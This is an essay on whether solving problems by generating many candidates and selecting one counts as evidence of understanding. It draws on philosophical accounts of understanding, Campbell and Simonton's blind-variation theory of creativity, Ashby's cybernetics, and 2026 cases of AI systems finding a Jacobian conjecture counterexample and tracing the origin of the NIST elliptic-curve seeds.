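# Whether success by generating many candidates and selecting one is evidence of understanding

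## What generate-and-select is and what understanding means

Generate-and-select solves a problem by producing several candidate answers and keeping one that passes a test. A chemist uses it when screening thousands of compounds for one that kills a bacterium, and a language model uses it when it writes a hundred programs and software tests accept one. Biologists describe evolution by natural selection in similar terms. The method can succeed even when nobody knows how to reach the answer directly, so the solution alone does not show whether the solver understood a great deal or nothing at all. People nevertheless tend to assume that whoever solved a problem understood it.

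### The parts of the process

A bicycle lock with four numbered wheels has 10,000 possible codes. A person who does not know the code can start at 0000 and count upwards, pulling on the shackle each time. At three seconds a try, testing every code takes a little over eight hours and is sure to open a working lock. A second person, who knows how cheap locks of this kind work, can also open it by keeping the shackle under tension and turning one wheel at a time to feel for the position where it gives. This takes at most forty checks.

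The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates, here the person trying codes in order from 0000. The *selector* is whatever chooses among them, here the lock's mechanism, which opens for only one of the 10,000 codes. A selector that checks correctness, as this one does, is also called a verifier. The *attempt budget*, written N, is the number of candidates the generator produces before the solver keeps one. In this example, N is about 5,000 on average and 10,000 at worst. *Retention* means keeping selected results so that they shape later candidates. If the person writes the code down, the first candidate tomorrow will be the right one; otherwise the search will start again at 0000.

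The second person also tries things and keeps what works. But because they know the mechanism, they can test one wheel at a time and keep each result before turning the next, which cuts 10,000 possibilities to forty. So "trial and error" and "working it out" are not separate kinds of method, and most real problem-solving mixes them.

Several things could get the credit for opening the lock. One is the generator's understanding, which explains the second person's success well but the first person's poorly. Another is the selector, because the notches in the wheels contain everything that distinguishes the right code from the wrong ones, and the person counting adds nothing to it. A third is the search itself, since 10,000 tries would have opened any working lock of this design, whoever did the counting. Some would credit only the whole system, because the person can't open the lock without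 its response, and the lock can't turn its own wheels. Choosing between these answers requires some idea of what understanding is, and philosophers have offered several.

### Accounts of understanding

Most accounts of understanding start by contrasting it with merely knowing facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and may know a lot while understanding very little.

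Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), takes understanding to be a grasp of dependence. Suppose a fire chief tells a child that faulty wiring caused a house to burn down. A child who merely accepts this and repeats it to friends does not yet understand why the house burned. The child begins to understand on seeing that there would have been no fire with sound wiring, and so how a change in one thing would, or would not, lead to a change in another. Grimm allows for dependence that is not causal in the ordinary sense, such as the dependence of a whole on its parts, and holds that understanding comes in degrees. A cook knows that the onions are causing the tears, but a chemist who knows which sulfur compounds are responsible understands more, because the chemist can also say which other vegetables would have the same effect. *Beyond explanation*, a later account in the same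 spirit, makes the degree of understanding proportional to how accurate and comprehensive a person's model of the dependence relations is. By this standard, the person who counted through the codes has learned only one dependence, that this code opens the lock and the earlier ones do not, and could not say what would happen if a locksmith cut a new notch in the third wheel.

On Grimm's account, however, the way a solver found an explanation does not count against its understanding. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader in a room of falsified history books who happens to pick up the only accurate one and learns from it why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Grimm is inclined, with some hesitation, to agree that this reader can understand why they did, because people judging understanding seem to care whether the ability is present and much less whether it arrived by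 chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) lists several philosophers who think sheer luck of this kind rules out understanding, including Grimm himself in the earlier *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (2006). If such luck is compatible with understanding, a solver that finds an explanation on its four-thousandth try may understand it from then on. Its many failed attempts would then be no evidence against its understanding now. They would only make its success weaker evidence that it understood beforehand.

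Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so is a matter of having certain abilities. Someone who understands has what she calls cognitive control over the relation between a fact and the reason for it, and so can explain it and draw further inferences from it. Her example, as Grimm reports it, is a person who believes on good authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared under better conditions. A solver that succeeds only by trying many things similarly has a correct answer but no control over the reasons for it. When the task is itself to explain something, a solver can produce hundreds of explanations and keep the one that an examiner likes. One good explanation obtained this way is weak evidence of the abilities Hills describes, which have to extend to questions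 nobody has yet asked.

De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, ask when a scientific theory is intelligible. Their criterion depends on context, so a theory can become intelligible, or stop being intelligible, as circumstances change. In the version that Grimm quotes from de Regt's later work, understanding a theory means being able to see in outline what typically follows from it before working out any numbers. Someone who understands gases can tell without an equation that pressure will build up in a sealed can over a fire. Of the accounts described here, this is probably the least favorable to generate-and-select. A program that simulates 10,000 bridge designs and keeps the stiffest has to simulate each one to find out how it behaves, whereas an engineer can often see from a sketch that a span will sag. De Regt does not reserve understanding for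 conscious beings, and according to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his collaborators have begun work on a benchmark of understanding for both humans and machines.

Finally, Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* argues that understanding a subject consists in having a small, accurate kernel of information and being able to generate from it whatever one needs to know about the subject. Whoever understands the subject better gets more useful information from a shorter description. Wilkenfeld observes that a student cramming for a logic exam may be able to recite a derivation of twenty or thirty steps that the teacher could not, but the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. One of Wilkenfeld's fellow students memorised an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

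On this account, a person who opens locks by exhaustive search does not thereby understand them superbly, even though "try every code until the shackle opens" is about as short as a kernel can be and yields the code of every working four-wheel lock. First, Wilkenfeld requires the understander to have some grasp of which information is relevant. A list of all 10,000 codes contains the right one but does not mark it, and the person identifies it only by testing codes on the lock. Second, Wilkenfeld denies that a person understands much if they simply know which button to push to launch a program that makes the predictions, because they do not possess the process that produces them. The person trying codes depends on the lock in a similar way, since without it their kernel generates only numbers.

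According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding requires no special abilities, only the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard the inadequate ones. Since that testing is a form of selection, if he is right, a solver that selects among explanations itself, and for good reasons, shows some understanding by doing so, even if it guessed the candidates. The person at the bicycle lock doesn't show understanding in this way, because the lock determines which combination works.

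These accounts differ over what is basic to understanding, but they overlap enough to give a working definition. Understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on each other, and it shows in the ability to explain, predict the effects of changes and solve new cases.

### Asking what a machine understands

The philosophers above had people in mind. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), offer a framework for putting the question to artificial systems. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and argue that "Does S understand T?" has no clear answer until someone specifies both. "Language" as a target could mean the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax. The system needs just as much care, and they distinguish four levels at which to describe it:

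- a *base system* is a general technique or architecture, such as large language models as a class;
- a *trained system* is one particular model with its training finished;
- an *embedded system* is a trained model with access to outside resources while it works, such as tools, the internet or a person's step-by-step prompts;
- a *distributed system* is the model and those resources taken as a unit, in which understanding need not reside in any single part.

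The last of these is a defensible version of the view that credit belongs to the whole system. When a language model writes a hundred programs and a set of tests picks one, the success belongs first to the model and the tests together. Deciding whether the model alone understands the programming problem requires further evidence. Wilkenfeld draws the boundary more tightly, giving a scientist who relies on a computer credit for the thinking the scientist can do but not for the calculation. In practice, an outsider may not know where the boundary lies. Chen and colleagues point out that many products presented as one trained model route questions between several models and tools, and a user who sees a single answer from such a product cannot tell how many candidates it discarded.

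The framework also requires specifying what kind of understanding is at issue. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the target. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can add requirements about the system's history or conscious experience. Chen and colleagues show why the choice matters by describing two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. A scientist who thinks test performance makes up at least part of understanding will rank LOOK-UP higher. One who treats performance as indirect evidence of something internal may well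 prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not. An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION, because it can answer questions about times that are missing from LOOK-UP's table.

LOOK-UP is a fair picture of what remains after a brute search when every result is kept. Imagine someone who has tried codes in order on every lock in a bicycle shed and written down the one that opened each. They can now open all of those locks at the first try, faster than the locksmith, but are helpless with a new one.

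The requirement about history need not count against something found by blind trial. Chen and colleagues mention a family of theories on which a mental state represents something because a process of selection, either natural selection or learning, gave it that function. On these theories, meaning comes from selection, at least for a system that retains what was selected.

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for assessing a claim of understanding: specifying the system, specifying the target, specifying the notion of understanding, checking whether the evidence fits that notion and is broad enough for the claim, and only then giving a verdict. For the person who counted through the codes, the system could be the person without the lock, the target the workings of the lock, and the notion an ability-based one. The evidence is one lock opened after several thousand tries. This falls well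 short of the claim, so at the fourth step the assessor would narrow the claim to something like "this person, given this lock and an afternoon, can find its code". Chen and colleagues deliberately endorse no single account of understanding, so two assessors who follow all five steps can still disagree, though they will know what they disagree about.

### Competence and performance

Understanding is difficult to judge because nobody observes it directly. Observers see performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, but usually want to draw conclusions about competence, which is what the system is able to do. Chen and colleagues note that performance can fail to reveal a competence that would appear under other conditions, and can also exceed any real ability. They cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions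 contained impossible streets. They also warn that a score becomes poor evidence of understanding once developers optimise a system for that score.

Luck can produce both kinds of error without any flaw in the test. If 10,000 strangers each guess one code for the bicycle lock, on average one of them will open it. That person is no more competent than the other 9,999, but the success will look like skill if nobody hears about the other attempts. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a locksmith with cold fingers misreads a wheel and the lock stays shut, an observer who sees only this attempt will conclude that the locksmith knows nothing about locks.

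Allowing more attempts reduces one of these errors but makes the other worse. Suppose the locksmith slips one time in five, independently on each attempt. Three failures in a row then happen less than once in a hundred, so a few retries will almost always reveal the competence. But a stranger without that competence who is allowed 5,000 different codes opens the lock half the time. People who evaluate language models often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is large, we should expect a high value both from a capable system that sometimes slips and from one that lacks the competence but has enough tries.

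## The generator: blind guesses and informed guesses

One of the two people at the bicycle lock knows nothing about which code will work, and the other knows how the mechanism behaves. Since 1960, psychologists and philosophers have disputed which of them a creative person resembles. The dispute began with *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, in which the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people gain new knowledge by producing ideas without knowing which will succeed, and then keeping the ones that do. If he is right, creative and ignorant solvers should both fail many times, and we can't tell them apart by their failures alone.

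### Campbell's theory and its forerunners

The idea was already a century old. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote in 1855 that invention depends so heavily on chance that an inventor's only hope is "multiplying the experiments". Paul Souriau in 1881 and the physicist Ernst Mach in 1896 took similar views, and Campbell's article quotes them at length. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the theory's main defender since the 1980s. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), he points out that Bain's book appeared four years before *On the Origin of Species*, so the theory does not need natural selection as a model. Campbell cited neither Darwin nor William James, whose 1880 version was openly Darwinian. Campbell did later extend the theory to cover the knowledge that organisms inherit.

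Campbell never defined "blind" exactly, but he gave two connotations of the word, which Simonton quotes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. One is that the variations do not depend on the conditions in which they occur. The other is that a correct trial is no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial.

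A blind guess need not be random. Someone trying to open a combination lock by counting up from 0000 follows a fixed rule, but the order of the codes has nothing to do with where the notches are. Random variation is always blind, but so is a systematic search through every possibility, which Campbell included among his examples. In 1974 he tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", which better conveys his point that the solver has no adequate reason to expect a particular candidate to work, but the word never caught on.

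The second connotation has two halves, and a language model can meet one without the other. Suppose someone puts the same question to a model 100 times, starting afresh each time. The fifth answer is exactly as likely to be right as the ninety-fifth, because no run can use the results of another. This is true whether the model is right 80 times in 100 or only once. Those two cases differ on the other half of the connotation, which concerns whether the right answer turns up more often than particular wrong ones. So the lack of improvement over a series of attempts is poor evidence that the generator was blind.

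### Simonton's formulas

Simonton tries to make the theory exact by describing each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. All three are subjective, in that they concern the person who has the idea rather than colleagues' later judgment of it.

- The initial probability, *p*, measures how readily the idea comes to that person. A value of 1 means immediately, 0.5 might mean after an hour or two of hard work, and 0 means that the idea comes only after a spell away from the problem.
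- The utility, *u*, measures how useful the idea turns out to be, for instance the share of the requirements for a light-bulb filament that a given material meets. In many puzzles it is simply 1 or 0.
- The prior knowledge, *v*, measures how much the person knew about that utility before testing the idea, from ignorance at 0, through an educated guess at about 0.5, to full expertise at 1.

A creative idea, for Simonton, has to be original, useful and surprising all at once, so he multiplies the three qualities together:

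c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

The sightedness of an idea is high when it comes readily, works, and comes from someone who already knew that it would work:

s = p × u × v

Simonton gives the example of an idea that is unlikely to occur to the person (p = 0.1) but works well (u = 0.9), as the person had a hunch it would (v = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, which Simonton rounds to 0.41, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

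Simonton's *p* is the initial probability that a person will produce a given candidate, which differs from the per-attempt success rate, although both are usually written *p*. If someone trying to open a four-digit lock always starts with 0000, that code has an initial probability of 1, but its probability of opening the lock is 1 in 10,000.

The extreme values give a small catalogue of ideas, with the names slightly simplified here:

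| Kind of idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine expertise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident prediction that fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aimless tinkering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known dead end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Creative discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both routine expertise and a lucky guess, the person gives the right answer at once. The two differ only in *v*, which an observer can't see. Simonton's example of a lucky guess is someone who habitually calls heads, unaware that the coin is loaded towards heads. So even success at the first attempt, with no search, does not establish that the guess was informed.

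Knowledge of dead ends shows only in the guesses a generator leaves out. A chemist explaining a fire today never considers phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. A generator's rejected candidates can therefore be evidence of what it knows. If a physicist proposes a hundred theories that all fail, but every one of them conserves energy, the failures are evidence that the physicist knows some physics.

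### Whether creative success can be foreseen

On these definitions, nobody can fully foresee a highly creative success. Creativity can't exceed 1 − v, so an idea whose usefulness the person was already 90% sure of scores at most 0.1, however original and useful it is. The formulas also imply that the square roots of c and s never add up to more than 1. An idea can therefore be equally creative and sighted only up to 0.25 on each scale, which it reaches when p and v are both 0.5 and u is 1. If it scores above 0.25 on one scale, it must score below 0.25 on the other.

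This follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment. Simonton considers the worry that the theory has become a tautology like "all bachelors are unmarried" and replies that the relation is more interesting than that. In a simulation of 10,000 random combinations of the three numbers, the highly sighted ideas all had low creativity, while the blind ones ranged from worthless to excellent. That seems a fair but limited reply. Most blind ideas are useless, so an idea's blindness doesn't show that it is creative.

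A low *v* does not rule out understanding, because *v* measures knowledge *that* a particular idea works, while understanding is a grasp of how things depend on each other. Either can be present without the other. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, has the equivalent of full prior knowledge about every entry it stores, but no understanding. James Watson tried out molecular models to see how the four bases of DNA pair up. By Simonton's account, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right but not which one, so *v* was about 0.25 for each. His final step was close to a blind pick, but reducing the structure of DNA to four options took a great deal of understanding. He could have narrowed the choice further with Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions in which the bases occur, but he did not use them.

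De Regt's criterion is harder to reconcile with creativity, because it requires that someone can see in outline what follows from a theory before calculating. By that standard, a solver does not fully understand a highly creative idea when it first occurs to them, and comes to understand it only later, if at all. A chemist who finds, without knowing why, that a common catalyst also works in a new reaction has succeeded but, as Simonton says, still has to work out what went right.

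### The dispute over sightedness

Many critics think Campbell's theory is wrong about creative people. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that creative people's ideas are directed from the start, and once compared belief in the theory to a "conventional religious faith". The philosopher Paul Thagard has also opposed the theory, and the psychologist Robert Weisberg has stressed that much of even exceptional creativity comes from expertise in a field and ordinary thinking.

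Simonton mainly answers that these critics either do not define sightedness or define it in conflicting ways. He adds that the theory doesn't deny expertise, because it concerns what people do when their expertise runs out. He responds to the complaint that blind variation leaves no room for intention by arguing that it demands more intention, since only a determined person keeps going through so many failures. His argument with Weisberg ran for years and has cooled as their positions came closer. One remaining disagreement is whether a creative idea has to be useful. If it does not, it hardly matters whether its creator knew it would be useful, and Simonton's formulas lose their purpose.

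The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner made a more technical objection, that a variation is either blind or it isn't. She started from a definition in evolutionary biology, under which a mutation is directed if it is more likely than the reverse mutation *because* it is fitter. Direction in this sense comes in degrees, but she argued that blindness is its complete absence. On this view a generator with even a slight useful bias is not blind, and hardly any human thinking counts as blind. Simonton answers that ordinary blindness comes in degrees too, since a person with 20/200 vision is legally blind and one with 20/250 vision sees even less. He also denies that a theory of creativity has to borrow its terms from biology.

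I think Simonton wins the argument about the word "blind", but in a way that somewhat weakens the theory. If blindness is a matter of degree, the claim that creativity requires it means only that creative people don't know for certain in advance what will work, which few of the critics would deny. They care about how blind human thinking usually is, and we can't settle this with the formulas because nobody has measured *v* across a large sample of discoveries.

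The psychologist Liane Gabora argues in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011) that creative minds work by "generating few possibilities intelligently". Human memory stores related things in overlapping ways, so one idea can call up another that shares features with it, even if the person has never connected them. A mind with such a memory doesn't need to produce many candidates.

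Gabora also argues that natural selection explains a change only when biases in the supply of variants are negligible. Black moths become common on black trees because birds eat the pale ones. If moths tended to produce black offspring whenever the trees darkened, that tendency would explain the change and selection would have little left to explain. Simonton can reply that his theory is no longer Darwinian, so this doesn't refute him. But the principle is useful well beyond their quarrel. The more a generator favors good candidates before any test, the more of the success belongs to the generator and the less to the selector. (The number of attempts makes it possible to put this share into bits.)

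They also disagree about what Picasso's 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica* show. Simonton separated the sketches into 79 images of individual figures and asked judges to order the images by their progress towards the finished painting. The judges largely agreed, and their ordering showed that Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version. One idea he abandoned was a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took the backtracking as a sign of blind variation.

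Gabora replies that Picasso may have switched from one part of the painting to another, and that he may have learned from an apparent detour what he needed for the next sketch. Each sketch also changed the standard by which he judged the next, so he never chose among a fixed set of candidates. These objections seem strong to me. A painter who understood what he was doing could leave the same sketches as one who was guessing blindly.

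In the 2022 article, Simonton concedes that his earlier equation of "blind" with "random" and the label "Darwinian" were unwarranted. He also accepts that single cases like *Guernica* can illustrate the theory but not confirm it. He proposes a better test, using a large and representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. If highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity.

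### The equal-odds rule

The largest concession concerns the most easily measured part of Simonton's work. In 1985 he moved from thoughts inside one person's head to finished products such as articles and compositions, which led to what he later called the equal-odds rule. Under this rule, the proportion of a creator's works that succeed is uncorrelated with how many works the creator produces. Someone with ten hits in 200 papers and someone with two hits in 40 both succeed 5% of the time, and the first is more famous only because they tried more often. If everyone had the same odds, a long list of successes would be evidence only of many attempts.

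The weaker half of the equal-odds rule, that people who produce more also produce more good work, has reasonable support. Simonton cites a brain-imaging study by Jung and colleagues (2015) in which the quality of people's ideas correlated highly with their quantity. The stronger half, that the ratio of good work to total work is constant, has less support. Kozbelt (2008) and Hass and Weisberg (2009) challenged it, and Simonton now accepts that work by Forthmann and colleagues (2021) disproved his assumption that the weaker half implies the stronger. He also says there was never a genuine justification for moving from thoughts to finished works. A published paper contains many ideas that have already survived their author's own selection, so its success or failure is little evidence of how blind the original guesses were. Whether the equal-odds rule is true doesn't settle whether Campbell's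 theory is true.

Finished works are often all we have for judging success by selection, though, and they can be informative. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is about equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of that person's publications. The timing looks random, but they also found stable differences between scientists. In their model, a paper's impact is the product of two factors: luck, which every scientist draws afresh for each paper from the same distribution, and a personal factor, Q, which stays roughly constant over a career.

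If one scientist's Q is five times another's, then with equal luck each of the first scientist's papers has five times the impact. The second can still match the first's typical paper with a lucky enough draw, and publishing more makes such a draw more likely. A single great success could therefore reflect either a high Q or many attempts, and distinguishing them requires looking at the general level of all the scientist's papers, including the forgotten ones. Q is not a measure of understanding, since a famous laboratory or a fashionable subject could also raise it. But it does show that scientists can have lasting differences in how often they succeed even if the timing of their successes is a matter of luck.

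### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI system helped settle a well-known mathematical question in a way that tests these ideas. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, was that every such map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

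On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted this map on X:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and in all higher ones. This does not settle the two-dimensional case.

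According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which worked on it during the World Cup final. The selector was ordinary algebra, which is excellent for this purpose because anyone can check the determinant and the three points. Two days later, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had checked both in the proof assistant Isabelle. The number of attempts allowed is unknown. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI.

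In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) thinks it highly unlikely that blind search could have found the counterexample, and supports this by comparing the number of conditions with the number of coefficients. The map has degree 7, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must vanish, which gives 1,329 conditions. (An early copy of the post on Tao's blog, What's new, has 1,299, an arithmetic error.) Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of one polynomial of degree 7, but the map has three such polynomials, so 360 is a fairer figure. Using the actual degrees of the three components, which are 7, 6 and 4, gives 679 conditions on 239 coefficients. These corrections weaken the argument but don't overturn it, since there are still nearly three times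 as many conditions as coefficients.

Counting of this kind shows what to expect from a typical polynomial, and the counterexample is far from typical. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, starts from a symmetry of the map: in a suitable form, multiplying the three inputs by λ, 1/λ and 1/λ² multiplies the three outputs in the same way. The paper shows that this symmetry and two simple conditions on the terms determine exactly which 16 terms appear. The symmetry also leaves at most 18 terms in the determinant that have to vanish. A generator restricted to maps of this kind would have to satisfy at most 18 conditions with 16 coefficients, a much less hopeless problem than Tao's.

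Even then, guessing would be a bad way to solve it. The coefficients of Alpöge's map are whole numbers between −3 and 12. Trying all 16 values for each of the 16 coefficients would mean checking about 18 billion billion maps, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion maps a second. Treating the conditions as equations and solving them is far quicker. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, did this by hand. He took x + x²y + x³z as the third component, made the other two linear in z, and at each later step made what seemed the simplest choice. After a few pages of algebra, he arrived at essentially Alpöge's map.

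Van den Essen's reconstruction makes the discovery look easy, but he had already seen the counterexample. A former student had also pointed out to him that its third component is a product of two simpler polynomials, which suggested where to start. This reminded him of a simpler polynomial, x + x²y. It can be extended to a three-dimensional counterexample, though he writes that even then he at first assumed this was too much to hope for. The reconstruction shows that elementary methods could have produced the counterexample, and that specialists who knew those methods had not looked in the right place.

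Some mathematicians credit the result to patience. benn's *Brute intelligence* quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who expected AI to find any short counterexample that people had missed because the search was "a pain". The essay calls the method "brute intelligence", in which a model comes up with dozens or hundreds of educated hypotheses, tests them, learns and adjusts. In another case it describes, the mathematician Dmitry Rybin disproved a different conjecture with ChatGPT by telling it to make a breakthrough and then sending three more messages that told it little more than to keep going.

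I don't think Blumberg and Tao contradict each other. Tao's argument counts against a generator that picks coefficients without regard to structure. Blumberg's patient search could be a search through structured families of maps, which is informed guessing repeated many times. The counterexample is therefore strong evidence that the generator was not blind. It is much weaker evidence about whether Fable saw why the map works or tried many promising forms until one passed. A record of its failed candidates would help decide which.

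Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". In this case, an explanation came quickly. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits a geometric explanation to a comment that Andy Jiang posted one day after the counterexample, also with the help of AI. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product and the map sends three points to one. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, we can still tell which root came from which polynomial after a small change to the product, so the map is locally reversible. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this construction that is equivalent to ordinary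 space. Tao calls the existence of such a slice a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Someone who follows this explanation can say what would happen if the construction changed. Understanding requires that ability, and the formula alone does not provide it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds on the geometry to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send arbitrarily many points to the same place. AI helped with the explanation after the map was public, but this does not show that Fable had the explanation when it found the map.

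### The elliptic-curve seeds

In the Jacobian case, the generator had to choose a promising family of candidates. In the second case, which Anthropic announced on October 16, 2026, people chose the wrong family. Some widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects internet connections, use "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to create a secret weakness. An agency employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for the answer.

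Three years later Anthropic reported, in its announcement *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had worked out the seeds' origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not a phrase, and the generator took its starting value from the clock. This makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda, who had offered the bounty, reproduced the result and wrote about it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

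The people guessing phrases were not blind in the everyday sense, because they had testimony from inside the agency. That testimony led them to a set of candidates that did not contain the answer. In Simonton's terms, they made a confident prediction that failed, and guessing more phrases would not have helped. Someone with no information might have been more willing to try other kinds of origin.

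Changing the kind of hypothesis also changed the size of the search. The number of possible jokes, with all their spellings and punctuation, has no natural limit, whereas a clock that counts seconds takes only about 31.5 million values in a year, which a computer can quickly search exhaustively. Most of the credit due to the generator therefore belongs to the idea of trying a clock. We can't tell from the half hour whether the model reached that idea by reasoning about how programmers of the time produced random numbers or by running through every kind of origin it could think of, because a fast model can discard a great many ideas in thirty minutes.

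## The selector: recognising a good candidate

Something has to pick out the good ideas, however a solver comes up with them. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that inventing is mostly choosing, because anyone can combine mathematical facts in new ways but nearly all the combinations are worthless. The poet Paul Valéry remarked that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to recognise which of them matter. He thought that what people call genius lies mostly with the one who chooses.

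Poincaré compared the inventor to an examiner who meets only the candidates who have passed an earlier exam. Worthless combinations rarely come to mind, and he supposed that an unconscious feeling for mathematical beauty keeps them out. If so, much of the choosing happens before the inventor is aware of it, and an observer would count it as part of the generator.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

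W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that problem-solving is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of "appropriate selection". Solving almost any puzzle means picking one element from a set, such as the right number of apples out of all possible numbers. Intelligence tests also require selection. For example, a child who explains how to look for a ball in a field has to pick one of the few suitable paths out of all the possible ones. Ashby concluded that if a machine persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, we could hardly deny that it was showing the behavioral equivalent of high intelligence.

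A machine that gives 1,000 answers, one of them right, has not yet selected anything. If a person then finds the right one, the person has done the selecting.

Ashby measured selection in bits, each of which halves the possibilities. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person narrows the pack by 2 bits and another by 3, at least 0.7 bits remain, and something has to supply them, even if only a coin toss. Ashby notes that Roman generals would make most of a decision themselves and leave the rest to the flight of birds. Chance can complete a selection, but it can't make it a good one. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

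Ashby still thought that people could build machines that choose better than they do, and compared such a machine to a crane. The driver moves a lever, and coal supplies the power that lifts the load. No more power comes out of the crane than went in, but the driver can now lift things that were far too heavy before. In another of his examples, someone uses about 1,000 bits of selection to build a thermostat, which then makes 36,500 one-bit corrections over a year, about 36 times as much selection as went into building it. The extra selection comes from outside, for instance from the water whose temperature the thermostat measures.

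Ashby described a problem-solving machine of this kind in the essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, also from 1956. Its user first states what would count as a solution, without having to know one. An economist might ask for an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A generator then supplies possibilities. Ashby thought this part was easy, because "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if we read each turn to the left or right as a binary digit, spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than 100,000 times a second. A selector rejects possibilities until it finds one that meets the user's criterion, and then the machine stops. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, adds that the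 designer need not know all the alternatives. The machine can therefore choose something its designer would never have thought of.

A generator this simple produces far too many candidates for the selector to test. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, and a device that tests a million strings a second would need about 300 million years, on average, to find the right one. Minsky (1961) made the general point in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that once we can check solutions, every well-defined problem is in one sense trivial, because an exhaustive search will find any solution that exists. But a full search of chess would involve some 10¹²⁰ moves, which no conceivable computer could complete.

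Ashby knew this, and proposed selecting among groups instead of individuals. Suppose someone wants to find one particular atom among the 10⁷³ or so that he estimated for the visible universe. Testing them one by one is hopeless, but asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains it finds it in just over four minutes, because 10⁷³ is about 2²⁴³.

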